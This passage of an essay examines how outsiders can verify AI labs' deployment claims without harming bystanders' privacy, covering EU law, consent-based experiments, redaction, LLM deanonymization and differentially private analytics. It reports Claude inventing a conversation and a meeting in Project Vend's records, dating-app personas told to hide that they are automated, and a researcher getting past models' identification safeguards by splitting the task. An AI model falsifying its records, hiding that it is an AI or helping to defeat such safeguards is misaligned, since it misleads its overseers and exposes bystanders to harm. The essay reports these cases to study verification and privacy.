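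Researchers may skip the Article 14 notice if giving it would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research, provided that they protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information. Article 13 contains no such exception, so researchers generally must still give the notice it requires. A team running a covert chat experiment might therefore be excused from telling people that it had read their old posts, but not from telling them that it was recording what they typed.

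These duties also affect anyone who checks a deployment claim. If a lab gives an auditor a list of phone numbers, the auditor has obtained personal data from someone other than the people it concerns, and may have to notify everyone on the list under Article 14. An auditor who planned to call 20 people could have to write to all 355.

Journalists have more freedom. Article 85 requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and to exempt journalism and academic writing from much of the GDPR where necessary. Countries have done this differently, so an article about a bystander may be lawful in one and unlawful in another. The Court has held that people who don't work for the press can be doing journalism, but that not everything published online counts. A lab's blog post about its own product would be a doubtful case.

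### Coded records and the recipient

Labs often propose to replace names with codes before they let an outsider see the records. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on such an arrangement in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular to comment on its decisions. It replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte, which had no access to the key. Some commenters complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them.

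The Court decided that coded data remain personal data for whoever has the key. For a recipient without the key, they are personal data only if the recipient could reasonably identify the people, taking into account everything else it has access to. The Court also held that someone's opinion is information about that person, so the SRB could not argue that the comments concerned only the bank.

The Court assessed the duty to give notice separately, from the SRB's point of view when it collected the comments. Since the SRB knew who the commenters were, it had to tell them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could have identified anyone. The case arose under the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but these use the same definition of personal data as the GDPR.

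Under the ruling, an auditor who receives properly coded transcripts from an AI lab may be able to analyse them without taking on the GDPR's duties. But when the lab's agents start collecting people's messages, the lab still has to tell those people who will receive them. If it decides to bring in an auditor only after a sceptical news story, it may be too late to give that notice. The ruling also doesn't mean that the lab may publish the coded transcripts, since some readers might be able to recognise people whom the auditor could not.

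### The duty to disclose an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. Providers can omit this information where it would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, and some law-enforcement systems are exempt. The dating-app personas in Anthropic's case, which were instructed never to admit that they were automated, would plainly violate Article 50 if anyone offered them in the EU today.

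The Act applies less clearly to covert research. It does not cover systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, so a university could argue that a purpose-built persuasion bot is exempt. A company that tests its commercial agent on strangers would find that argument much harder to make. The Act also excludes testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

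Even full compliance would leave most of a bystander's questions unanswered. Someone told "I am an AI assistant" still doesn't know that a lab will count the conversation in a published result, or that an auditor may read it. The disclosure does give people a chance to leave, but it probably also changes how those who stay behave, which is why the Zurich team did not disclose.

### Asking people first

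Researchers can often withhold a key detail from participants while still telling them about the study. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), everyone gave informed consent to a conversation without learning whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers assigned partners at random, and an ethics committee at the University of Oxford approved the plan. Like the Zurich team, they could compare AI with human persuaders, but they did not need to deceive a forum.

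A long study can also make participants less conscious of being watched. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants by 0.36, about ten times as much. Kalla concludes that the usual survey experiments, in which people cannot avoid the argument, probably overstate the danger. Critics of consent-based research are right that an artificial setting can distort results, but Kalla made the setting more natural while still using recruited participants.

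A team testing agents that approach people could tell them about the test and hide only when it will happen. For example, a dating app could ask its members whether they would accept a few AI matches at some point in the next six months. The agents would contact only those who said yes, much as the DateBench team plans to use people who opted in. Volunteers would be a little more suspicious than other members at first, but few people stay on their guard for six months. They would still differ from other members in other ways, since they would probably be more curious about AI and less likely to be hiding the account from a spouse.

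Anthropic chose an even more convenient group for *Project Deal* (2026) and recruited its own staff. Sixty-nine employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then negotiated with one another on Slack, the company's messaging system, without human help. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to hand over the goods.

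The employees did not know that Anthropic was also comparing two models. It ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Anthropic revealed which run was real only after participants had completed a survey. That run used Opus for everyone, so nobody lost money because of the concealed comparison.

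Because the participants had consented, Anthropic could ask them how fair each deal seemed, evidence it could never have obtained from bystanders. They rated the two models' deals almost identically (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 (61%) preferred their results with Opus. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 42% to 76%, so a fairly strong preference for Opus remains possible.

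The drawback was that the participants were unusually friendly traders. They had volunteered, worked for the company that made the agents and would see one another at work. One told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler". Strangers on a classified-ads site have less reason to worry about that. Also, people who distrust Anthropic will not be much reassured when its own employees confirm the result.

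Project Vend, a shopkeeping experiment by Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs, had the opposite problem. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Customers immediately tried to make it misbehave. They talked it into discounts and free goods, and started a craze for tungsten cubes, which it sold at a loss. Ordinary customers would probably have bought fewer of the cubes and more snacks such as crisps, so the shop's losses are weak evidence of how an AI-run shop would do on a high street.

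The experimenters also kept outside suppliers from becoming bystanders. Claude's emails to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, which posed as the wholesaler. This protected real businesses from an erratic customer, but it meant the experimenters couldn't learn how those businesses would have treated Claude.

Participants who knew about the experiment helped expose false entries in Claude's records. Claude invented a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, and an actual employee there pointed out that no such person existed. Later, Claude's notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. People who know they are in an experiment can correct the record without anyone having to track them down.

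By December 2025 the staff had grown used to the shop and were testing it less. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how the company therefore let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try it in their newsroom. The reporters were not typical customers either, but they were much better participants for verification than employees because they did not work for Anthropic and could publish their own account.

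### Telling people afterwards

A team that did not ask people first can still debrief them and let them withdraw. Withdrawals make the result less certain, but the team can show by how much. Suppose DateBench debriefed its matches and 100 of the 1,277 removed their conversations. The success rate among the rest would be 21.7% if all 100 had given a phone number and 30.2% if none had. If the team published the number of withdrawals, readers could work out this range without the team keeping anything about the people who left.

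A debriefing can also invite people to confirm that the conversation was genuine. The team would write to them through the dating app, explain what had happened and give them the address of an outside checker. Anyone who wanted to could contact the checker, who would never receive the details of people who didn't respond. This is less intrusive than an unexpected phone call, although the message could still upset someone.

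Volunteers alone would prove little about the whole list. If 60 of the 355 people volunteered, the checker could confirm 60 entries, assuming none were friends of the team. The other 295 might be invented, or might belong to people who were embarrassed, angry or no longer using the app. The checker would learn more by choosing 50 entries at random, having the app deliver the invitations and reporting every outcome. If 30 people confirmed, two denied it and 18 did not answer, between 60% and 96% of the sample would be genuine.

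The wide range comes almost entirely from the people who did not answer. A team that recruits its participants can narrow the range by asking them at enrolment whether a checker may call them later. The checker could then call 187 people, or all 355, and none of them would learn from the call that they had been part of an experiment.

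## Can a lab publish the conversations with the names removed?

A lab could spare people those phone calls by publishing the transcripts so that readers can judge the conversations for themselves. It would first de-identify them, which means removing or altering details so that a record can no longer be traced to a person. Names, phone numbers and email addresses are direct identifiers, because each can identify someone on its own. Indirect clues, such as a job, a town or an illness, usually identify someone only in combination. Software can search for the direct identifiers and replace each with a label such as "[NAME]". People then read the transcripts and decide which remaining clues to delete or make vaguer.

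### Redacting one email

Take an invented example. A lab reports that its agent is good at haggling with small businesses, and that it once talked a piano tuner down by 18%. The agent signed itself "Daniel" and mentioned a cheaper quote from the mainland. The tuner replied:

> Hi Daniel, I normally charge £85 but I could do £70 if you can take the morning of Thursday 14 May. My husband has dialysis in the afternoons, so I need to fill my mornings. Let me know soon, as I'm the only tuner on Morsay! Ruth Calder, Calder Pianos, 07700 900417

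The lab starts by removing people's names, the business's name and the phone number. This stops strangers from finding Ruth by searching for those details online, but it also stops sceptics from phoning her, which was the most direct way to confirm that the exchange took place.

"The only tuner on Morsay" identifies Ruth almost as surely as her name does, so the lab deletes that phrase too. Readers then can't check that the business exists or compare the £85 with the prices on its website, so they can't rule out that Ruth charges everyone £70 and the agent achieved nothing.

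A neighbour who saw Ruth's van outside a house that morning could use the date to identify her. A checker could also use it, and might ask the owner of the piano whether anybody came to tune it that day. If the lab removes the date, it protects Ruth from the neighbour, but the checker can no longer do this.

Her husband's treatment has to go as well. In a small place, people know who is on dialysis, and he is a bystander too, although he never wrote to anybody. However, deleting that sentence makes the agent look better than it was. In the full email, Ruth lowers her price because she needs work in the mornings. In the redacted one, she seems to give way because the agent mentioned a cheaper quote:

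> Hi [NAME], I normally charge £85 but I could do £70 if you can take [TIME]. Let me know soon!

Someone who knows Ruth's prices or the way she writes might still recognise her. A very cautious lab would paraphrase the email as "a tradesperson offered a discount of nearly a fifth for a particular time slot". Hardly anyone could identify Ruth from that, but readers could no longer judge for themselves what she agreed to, and would learn little more than they would from one entry in a table of totals.

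The lab also has to redact the agent's side of the conversation, because the agent's replies can repeat names and personal details, as in "Thanks, Ruth, I hope your husband feels better soon".

### What software finds and misses

OpenAI released a free redaction model, Privacy Filter, on 22 April 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It is small enough to run on a laptop, so a lab doesn't have to send unredacted messages to another company. It flags eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that the filter found 98% of the personal information in a benchmark of synthetic text, and that 94% of what it flagged was personal.

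The filter did much worse in harder tests by de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase like "my number is" came just before them, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% when there was no such phrase. It never found more than 41% of addresses. If the DateBench team ran its conversations through the filter and 8% of the 355 phone numbers were missed, 29 people's numbers would end up online. A simple search for long strings of digits would catch most of those, but not a number spelled out in words. When de Bourcy and colleagues disguised personal details in that way, the filter found 67% of them.

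Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 benchmarks. In English customer-support messages it found 84% of the personal details, but fewer than half of its flags were correct. Uppala counted only exact matches, a stricter test than OpenAI's main measure. False alarms don't hurt bystanders, but they can remove evidence. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter blanks out a product's launch date along with the names, and an outsider might want that date to check whether the launch happened.

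The filter also scored close to zero on names in Ukrainian and Persian in Uppala's tests, but de Bourcy and colleagues found that it caught 89% of personal details in Russian and 86% in Arabic. Uppala used encyclopaedic text, which probably names many public figures whom the filter is meant to leave alone. The filter's performance on private chats in these languages is probably somewhere in between.

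None of the eight categories covers a phrase like "the only tuner on Morsay". De Bourcy and colleagues designed the filter to keep context that isn't strongly tied to a person. They warn that it doesn't guarantee anonymity, and they recommend human review for sensitive material. A careful reviewer would probably notice the phrase about Morsay, but human review also lets more strangers read about the dialysis.

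### When a transcript counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a lab has good reason to want its transcripts to qualify. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, set out three tests in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The public could comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

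"No Record Isolation" means that the data contain no combination of details that is unique to one person. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. "No Linkage", as summarised in McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, means that nobody can connect the data to another dataset about the same person. "No Inference" means that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about someone. Guessing that Connor likes green because it is a popular colour doesn't count, since the guess rests on a fact about people in general.

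Ruth's email still fails all three tests if the lab removes only her name, business and phone number. She is the only tuner on the island, anyone can match her to a business listing, and the reader then learns that her husband is ill. Data that pass all three tests are safely anonymous. If they fail any of them, the lab has to consider whether anybody could realistically identify the person.

The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues, neighbours, investigative journalists and criminals among the people who might try to identify someone in a dataset. It warns labs not to assume that nobody would be motivated to try, and expects AI agents to make trying easier. It considers a dataset anonymous only if everyone in it is protected. If readers could identify just one of DateBench's 1,277 matches, the team would have to treat the whole set as containing personal data, unless it handled that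 conversation separately. The team also shouldn't describe the transcripts as "anonymous" or "de-identified".

In its guidance *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), suggests imagining a "motivated intruder" who tries to identify people in the data as a starting point. *Data anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm Boyes Turner, describes the intruder as reasonably competent, with access to the internet and willing to question people who know the person they are trying to identify. A lab can run this test by paying someone to try to identify people in the conversations before it publishes anything.

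In a research pilot, Anthropic gave outsiders summaries instead of conversations. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) assumes that an intruder trying to identify people has the most capable AI models, and adds that the intruder may succeed without finding a single name. Narrowing a group of people who like swimming to twenty candidates does little harm, but doing the same to people who want advice on ending a relationship is much worse. Dating-app conversations are closer to the second case.

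### Finding the interviewees

In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 transcripts, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested the redaction on the 125 interviews with scientists. Li had one model pick out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work, then had an agent search the web for publications that matched each description and rate its confidence. The agent reported high confidence for seven interviews, and Li confirmed six of them by hand. Some of the publications were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Commercial models have safeguards against identifying people, but Li got past them by dividing the job into harmless-looking tasks.

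Anthropic told Li that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". This is a reasonable defence with respect to the participants, although the interviewer had assured many of them that it would not personally attribute anything they said. The participants' consent doesn't cover the bystanders they talked about. Li noticed that some scientists had implicitly criticised colleagues, and anyone who identifies one of these scientists can probably identify the colleagues too.

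Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had got nine right and two wrong. Two other teams tried to identify the people in all 1,250 interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) reports verifiable evidence of identity for 53, including cases where the agent had only narrowed the search to a small group such as a paper's authors. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The rate was lower than for the scientists, probably because most people's work doesn't lead to a publication.

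At a 3.4% identification rate, about 44 of DateBench's 1,277 matches would be identifiable. The number might be lower, since people say less about their work on a dating app than in an interview about it. But at Li's prices, an attacker could try to identify all 1,277 for less than $640, and could attempt blackmail after identifying just one married person from an embarrassing conversation.

These researchers couldn't measure how many people they had missed, because they didn't know who the interviewees were. Wen and Li therefore created a test with known answers. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum and linked to pages about themselves. A model used those pages to write a fictional interview with each person, and models and human reviewers then checked the interviews for direct identifiers. The best of 15 attacking set-ups named the right person in 48% of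 the interviews. Using only what they had learned in training, three models could identify between 15% and 28% of the people, so taking down a web page would not fully protect the person it described.

Lermen and colleagues also tested their agent on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing direct identifiers from their profiles. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and about 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. Like Wen and Li's subjects, these users had revealed their identities online, so most bystanders should be harder to identify.

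People are also easier to identify when they have written more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' comments about films into two profiles and had models match them up. When the system was tuned so that 90% of its matches were right, it correctly matched 3% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48% of those with ten or more. A short chat is therefore safer to publish than a long one. Giving a bystander a new code in each conversation is also safer than reusing the same one, although readers then can't count how many different people the agent contacted.

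Wen and Li compared several ways of redacting 143 of their interviews. At least one of 12 attacking set-ups had already solved each of these interviews. The table shows the attackers' average success rate.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Names and similar details masked | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Details masked, then text paraphrased | 1.50% | 45.9% |
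| Identifying phrases deleted | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking names was the weakest defence. At least one attacker could still identify 122 of the 143 people. Deleting identifying phrases worked much better. Wen and Li chose the phrases with a small model they trained on evidence from earlier attacks, including the attackers' search queries, which showed what clues had been useful.

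False details protected people about as well, but they are a poor choice for a lab that wants readers to believe it. A reader who looked one up would find that it was wrong, and couldn't tell whether the lab had changed it to protect somebody or had invented the whole conversation. Moving Ruth to another island might also lead readers to the real piano tuner there. And several of the attacking models noticed that the false details didn't fit, dismissed them as transcription errors and named the right person anyway. (Instructing the attacking models to respect privacy cut their success rate to 21.6%, but a real attacker is unlikely to do that.)

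### Copies and forgeries

Ruth still has her original email, however well the lab redacts its copy. If the lab publishes any of her sentences, she may recognise them, and so may her husband or a friend she showed them to. The EDPB considers linkage unlikely when information has not been recorded anywhere else, but both sides of an online conversation usually have a copy.

Ruth might learn from the published transcript that Daniel was a program. She might also object that the lab had made her look like a pushover by cutting her reason for giving the discount. To correct the record, she would have to identify herself and probably mention her husband's illness.

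A bystander's copy of the conversation could help outsiders verify the claim, as Rob Pike's did with the AI Village. But Pike was angry enough to post the email he received, and most people will never see the lab's transcripts. So if no bystander disputes the transcripts, that is very weak evidence that they are genuine.

Redacted transcripts are also easy to fake. Wen and Li showed 30 people real interviews from Anthropic's collection and fake ones written by a small OpenAI model. The participants judged 49.3% of them correctly, which is about chance. They rated 105 of 150 fakes and 103 of 150 real interviews as real.

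An experienced investigator with more time might do better, for example by looking for a business that doesn't exist or a date that falls on the wrong day of the week. But a lab removes those details to protect bystanders, so a forger can write "[NAME]" and "[PLACE]" instead of inventing people and places that a reporter could try to check.

Publishing redacted transcripts makes more sense when readers trust that the conversations happened but doubt how the lab counted them. DateBench's team could publish only the few lines around each supposed agreement, with the times and places blanked out. That would be enough for readers to decide for themselves whether "maybe next week" was an agreement to meet.

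## Can outsiders study the records without reading them?

A lab can also keep its transcripts private and let outsiders submit questions about them. A language model on the lab's own servers answers each question for every conversation, and the lab returns only totals and short summaries. Without reading any messages, a sceptic could learn from the DateBench team how many of the 1,277 matches asked whether they were talking to a bot, and how many of those gave a phone number anyway.

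### From conversations to clusters

Anthropic built a system of this kind, first called Clio and now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A model reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions, such as what task the person wanted help with. If a question has a fixed set of possible answers, the system counts them. If it is open-ended, the model writes a short answer, and software converts that answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups similar answers into clusters. Finally, a model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and short description for it.

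Anthropic tells the models at both stages to leave out private details. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes descriptions that still contain private details. Tamkin and colleagues count a detail as private even if it points only to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. When they audited the results from 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions.

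They also tested accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. The system put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, DateBench's 1,277 would cost about 62 cents, so cost is not a good reason to refuse a sceptic's question.

The 94% figure applies only to topics, but sceptics usually want to know about behaviour. Anthropic cautions that it did not validate the system on questions about how the model behaved or how people felt. A model that has to answer will do so even when the chat contains no evidence. For example, if asked about people's attitude to running, it might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes exercise. Similarly, if a sceptic asked how DateBench's agents deceived each match, the model would probably report a deception in every chat, including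 the honest ones. Allowing "none" as an answer helps.

Anthropic also warns that the descriptions tend to exaggerate harm, partly because its instructions favour clusters that describe harmful behaviour clearly. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore recommends using questions with fixed answers to measure how common something is, and clusters to find out what each answer covers.

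### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a pilot in which three outside groups used the system for their own research: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the pilot as probably the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data.

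Each group wrote its own questions and first tried them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The researchers could read those conversations and see whether the answers made sense. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the final questions. Anthropic then ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026, and its staff read every cluster description before passing it on.

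The contracts allowed Anthropic to review the work for user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. The groups could otherwise publish what they liked, even if it was inconvenient for Anthropic. The table shows how much Anthropic changed or held back.

| Group | Conversations from | Clusters redacted or removed | Share of conversations in them |
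|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic redacted descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards but kept most descriptions of what they had been trying to do. It told the researchers which clusters it had changed and why. The percentages don't include one Oxford question. Anthropic withdrew all the results for that question because it suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. That is a good reason, but nobody at Oxford could read the conversations to check whether the suspicion was right.

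The trial runs had not revealed every such problem. WildChat's users are more casual and creative than Claude's, and some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on the real data. Anthropic's researchers deal with this by rewording their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not do so because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

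The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. In the Oxford group's early results, people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed, though the influence could have run in either direction.

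METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones. The estimate depends on Claude's guesses about how long each task would have taken without AI. To check such guesses, METR compared them with real completion times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. Other researchers who can't read the conversations could likewise test the model on cases where someone else has already measured the right answer.

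The groups chose their own questions and drew their own conclusions, but they depended on Anthropic for every step in between. Anthropic picked groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the runs and had the final say on which data to share. It also released the same cluster data to the public, so other researchers can at least check whether the groups' conclusions follow from the data they received.

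Before the release, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy researchers at Imperial College London, along with $1,000 in Claude credits and an offer of more. The researchers had two weeks to identify a user or cause any of the other harms Anthropic had listed in advance, and they failed. But they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The audit is good evidence that a determined stranger could not identify users from the published clusters.

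### Users and everyone else

The pilot provides little evidence about agents that contact strangers, because it excluded customers of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who uses the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. An agent that emails thousands of people is much more likely to run through the API than through a personal account. Anthropic could technically have included this traffic, since Tamkin and colleagues say it already runs the system on some API traffic for safety investigations. In those investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster sizes, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

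Anthropic's privacy standard covers bystanders, since one of the harms it lists is someone learning a sensitive fact about "an identifiable person", who need not be a user. But the minimum cluster sizes are based on the number of users' accounts and conversations, not the number of bystanders involved. Suppose 60 people on the invented island of Morsay each ask Claude to help them get a lower price from Ruth, the island's only piano tuner. The resulting cluster could pass a minimum of 50 accounts even though every conversation in it is about Ruth. Her privacy would then depend on the models and Anthropic's staff noticing that "a piano tuner on a small island" describes one person.

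The same rule would make the system useless for checking DateBench if the team ran all its agents from one account, because the system would discard all 1,277 conversations for coming from too few users. A lab that wanted to answer questions about a single deployment would have to set a minimum number of bystanders instead. Even then, the system would miss rare events. If an agent threatened only one match, the system would leave that out, though it might be the most important fact in the records.

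Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker may be able to defeat these safeguards by planting conversations. They built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 WildChat conversations plus synthetic medical chats as targets. Many of the medical chats were about someone other than the user, such as a father with a history of lung cancer. Acting as attackers who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, they planted chats designed to make the system reveal the illness. When the copy ran on Claude models, they named the right illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for an educated guess.

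A more cautious version of the attack guessed only when the illness appeared in a description. It guessed in 17% of cases and was right every time. Asking a model to check the descriptions did not help. Across four families of models, the attack revealed an illness in 163 clusters, and the checking model approved all of them, scoring each above half of the maximum for privacy.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. The attacker would have to plant conversations before knowing the study's dates or questions, and enough of them would have to survive random sampling and then staff review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the outside researchers do know the questions in advance, and that these researchers or their acquaintances could misuse that knowledge. They also point out that the Imperial audit did not cover attackers of this kind.

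Anthropic is probably right about its own pilot, since even 250,000 conversations are a small sample of its traffic. The attack also got harder as the collection grew. With 100,000 conversations, it revealed only 2% of the illnesses, even though the attackers knew five symptoms. The records behind a deployment claim are often much easier to attack. DateBench has only 1,277 conversations, and a team trying to prove its total would have to include them all.

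### Adding noise to a count

Even a plain total can reveal private information about one person. Suppose DateBench reports 355 phone numbers, one match asks the team to delete his data, and the team corrects the figure to 354. Anyone who knows about his request now knows that he gave the agent his number.

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from such a comparison by making the published result partly random. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results E,

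Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets how much one record can affect the chance of any result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, and is zero in the simplest case. With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7. A result that had a 10% chance without the man's record can have at most a 27% chance with it, so nothing the team publishes can make anyone very sure that his record was there.

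The Laplace mechanism is the usual way to achieve this for a count. The team adds a random number z to the true count, drawing z from a distribution with density (1/2b) × e^(−|z|/b). The scale b is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one person can change the count. Including or leaving out the man changes the true count by at most Δ, so it changes the probability density of any published value by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

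The chance that the noise is larger than t in either direction is e^(−t/b). If each person can change the count by at most one and ε = 1, then b = 1, and a published count of 355 has a chance of e^(−3), or about 5%, of being off by more than 3. An error of up to 3 would still leave DateBench's success rate between 27.6% and 28.0%, which is precise enough for most readers.

Answering more questions from outsiders means weaker privacy or noisier answers, because the epsilons add up. If the team also published the number of agreements to meet with ε = 1, the total for each person would be 2. To answer 100 questions about the same people with a total of 1, the team would have only 0.01 for each question. More than a third of the time, the noise would then shift a count by over 100 either way, making a count of 355 almost useless. The team would have to decide which sceptics' questions mattered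 most.

The calculation also assumes that each person appears only once. DateBench had 15 profiles, and a man who matched with all of them could have given his number 15 times. To protect him fully with ε = 1, the team would need 15 times as much noise, enough to move the count by up to 45. Protecting each conversation separately requires less noise but gives much weaker protection to the people who talked most.

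### Chat data at Google

Google's Urania applies differential privacy to a system much like Clio. It adds noise when it chooses cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it drops clusters whose noisy count is too low. A model then picks up to five keywords per conversation from a list prepared in advance, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes each cluster's description from the most frequent keywords alone and never sees a conversation, so it can't be made to repeat one.

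The noise can hide many of the topics people discuss. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's summaries with those from a version of Clio without formal guarantees. At the weakest privacy setting they tested, Urania covered 72% of the topics, and at the strictest it covered 8%. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Model judges still preferred Urania's summaries in most comparisons, but the summaries can't help an outsider study a topic they leave out.

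Google has since used Urania on a large scale. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people created or edited images into about 800 clusters, without looking at any prompts or pictures. They kept the total ε for all their statistics at or below 0.04. Random sampling probably helped keep it that low, since an outsider who doesn't know whether a conversation was sampled learns less from the result. If the DateBench team used an ε of 0.04 for its one count, the noise could move that count from 355 down to 280 or up to 430.

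Nearly 80% of the conversations in the social and viral clusters involved pictures of people, some of whom were presumably friends or relatives who had never used Gemini. Urania's guarantee covers everything in a conversation, so it protects them as well as the user, but it covers only one conversation at a time. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) notes that there is therefore no fixed limit on what the results may reveal about a user with many conversations, and proposes capping each user's total contribution. A cap per user still wouldn't protect Ruth if she appeared in 60 customers' conversations. To protect her, the lab would have to identify her so that it could find the conversations about her and limit their combined effect.

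Bystanders also appear in transcripts from Google's Recorder app, which people use to record speech, including business meetings. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google has a model sort the transcripts by topic and publishes only counts with random noise added. Google does this inside secure hardware, which lets outsiders confirm which programs handled the data. In a sample transcript from a talk by Tandon (2026), the speaker reads out somebody else's email address, a phone number and a client's address. Under this system, Google's analysts would learn only roughly how many recordings were reminders and how many were meetings.

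### OpenAI's clean room

For OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues had models classify a large sample of conversations. According to Harvard D3, software first removed personal details, and the researchers saw only the classifications. They found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%.

The researchers also wanted to know how use varied with people's jobs, which the chats alone could not show. They used a data clean room, a restricted environment where an outside company held the data and ran only queries approved in advance. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that the clean room returned results only for groups of 100 or more users.

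Minimum group sizes give weaker protection than differential privacy, because comparing two large groups that differ by one person can reveal information about that person. But the clean room let the researchers combine chat data with information about the same people from other sources, which the groups in Anthropic's pilot couldn't do.

A clean room could help check DateBench's claim if the dating app agreed to cooperate. The team would give an outside company its list of 355 phone numbers, the app would supply the messages from the 15 profiles, and the company would report only how many of the numbers appeared in them. The company could also count the profiles' conversations, which would show whether the team had left any out. The app might well refuse, or close the accounts. If it cooperated, it would be sharing its members' messages with another company, so the legal duties to notify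 those members could still apply.

### What the lab still controls

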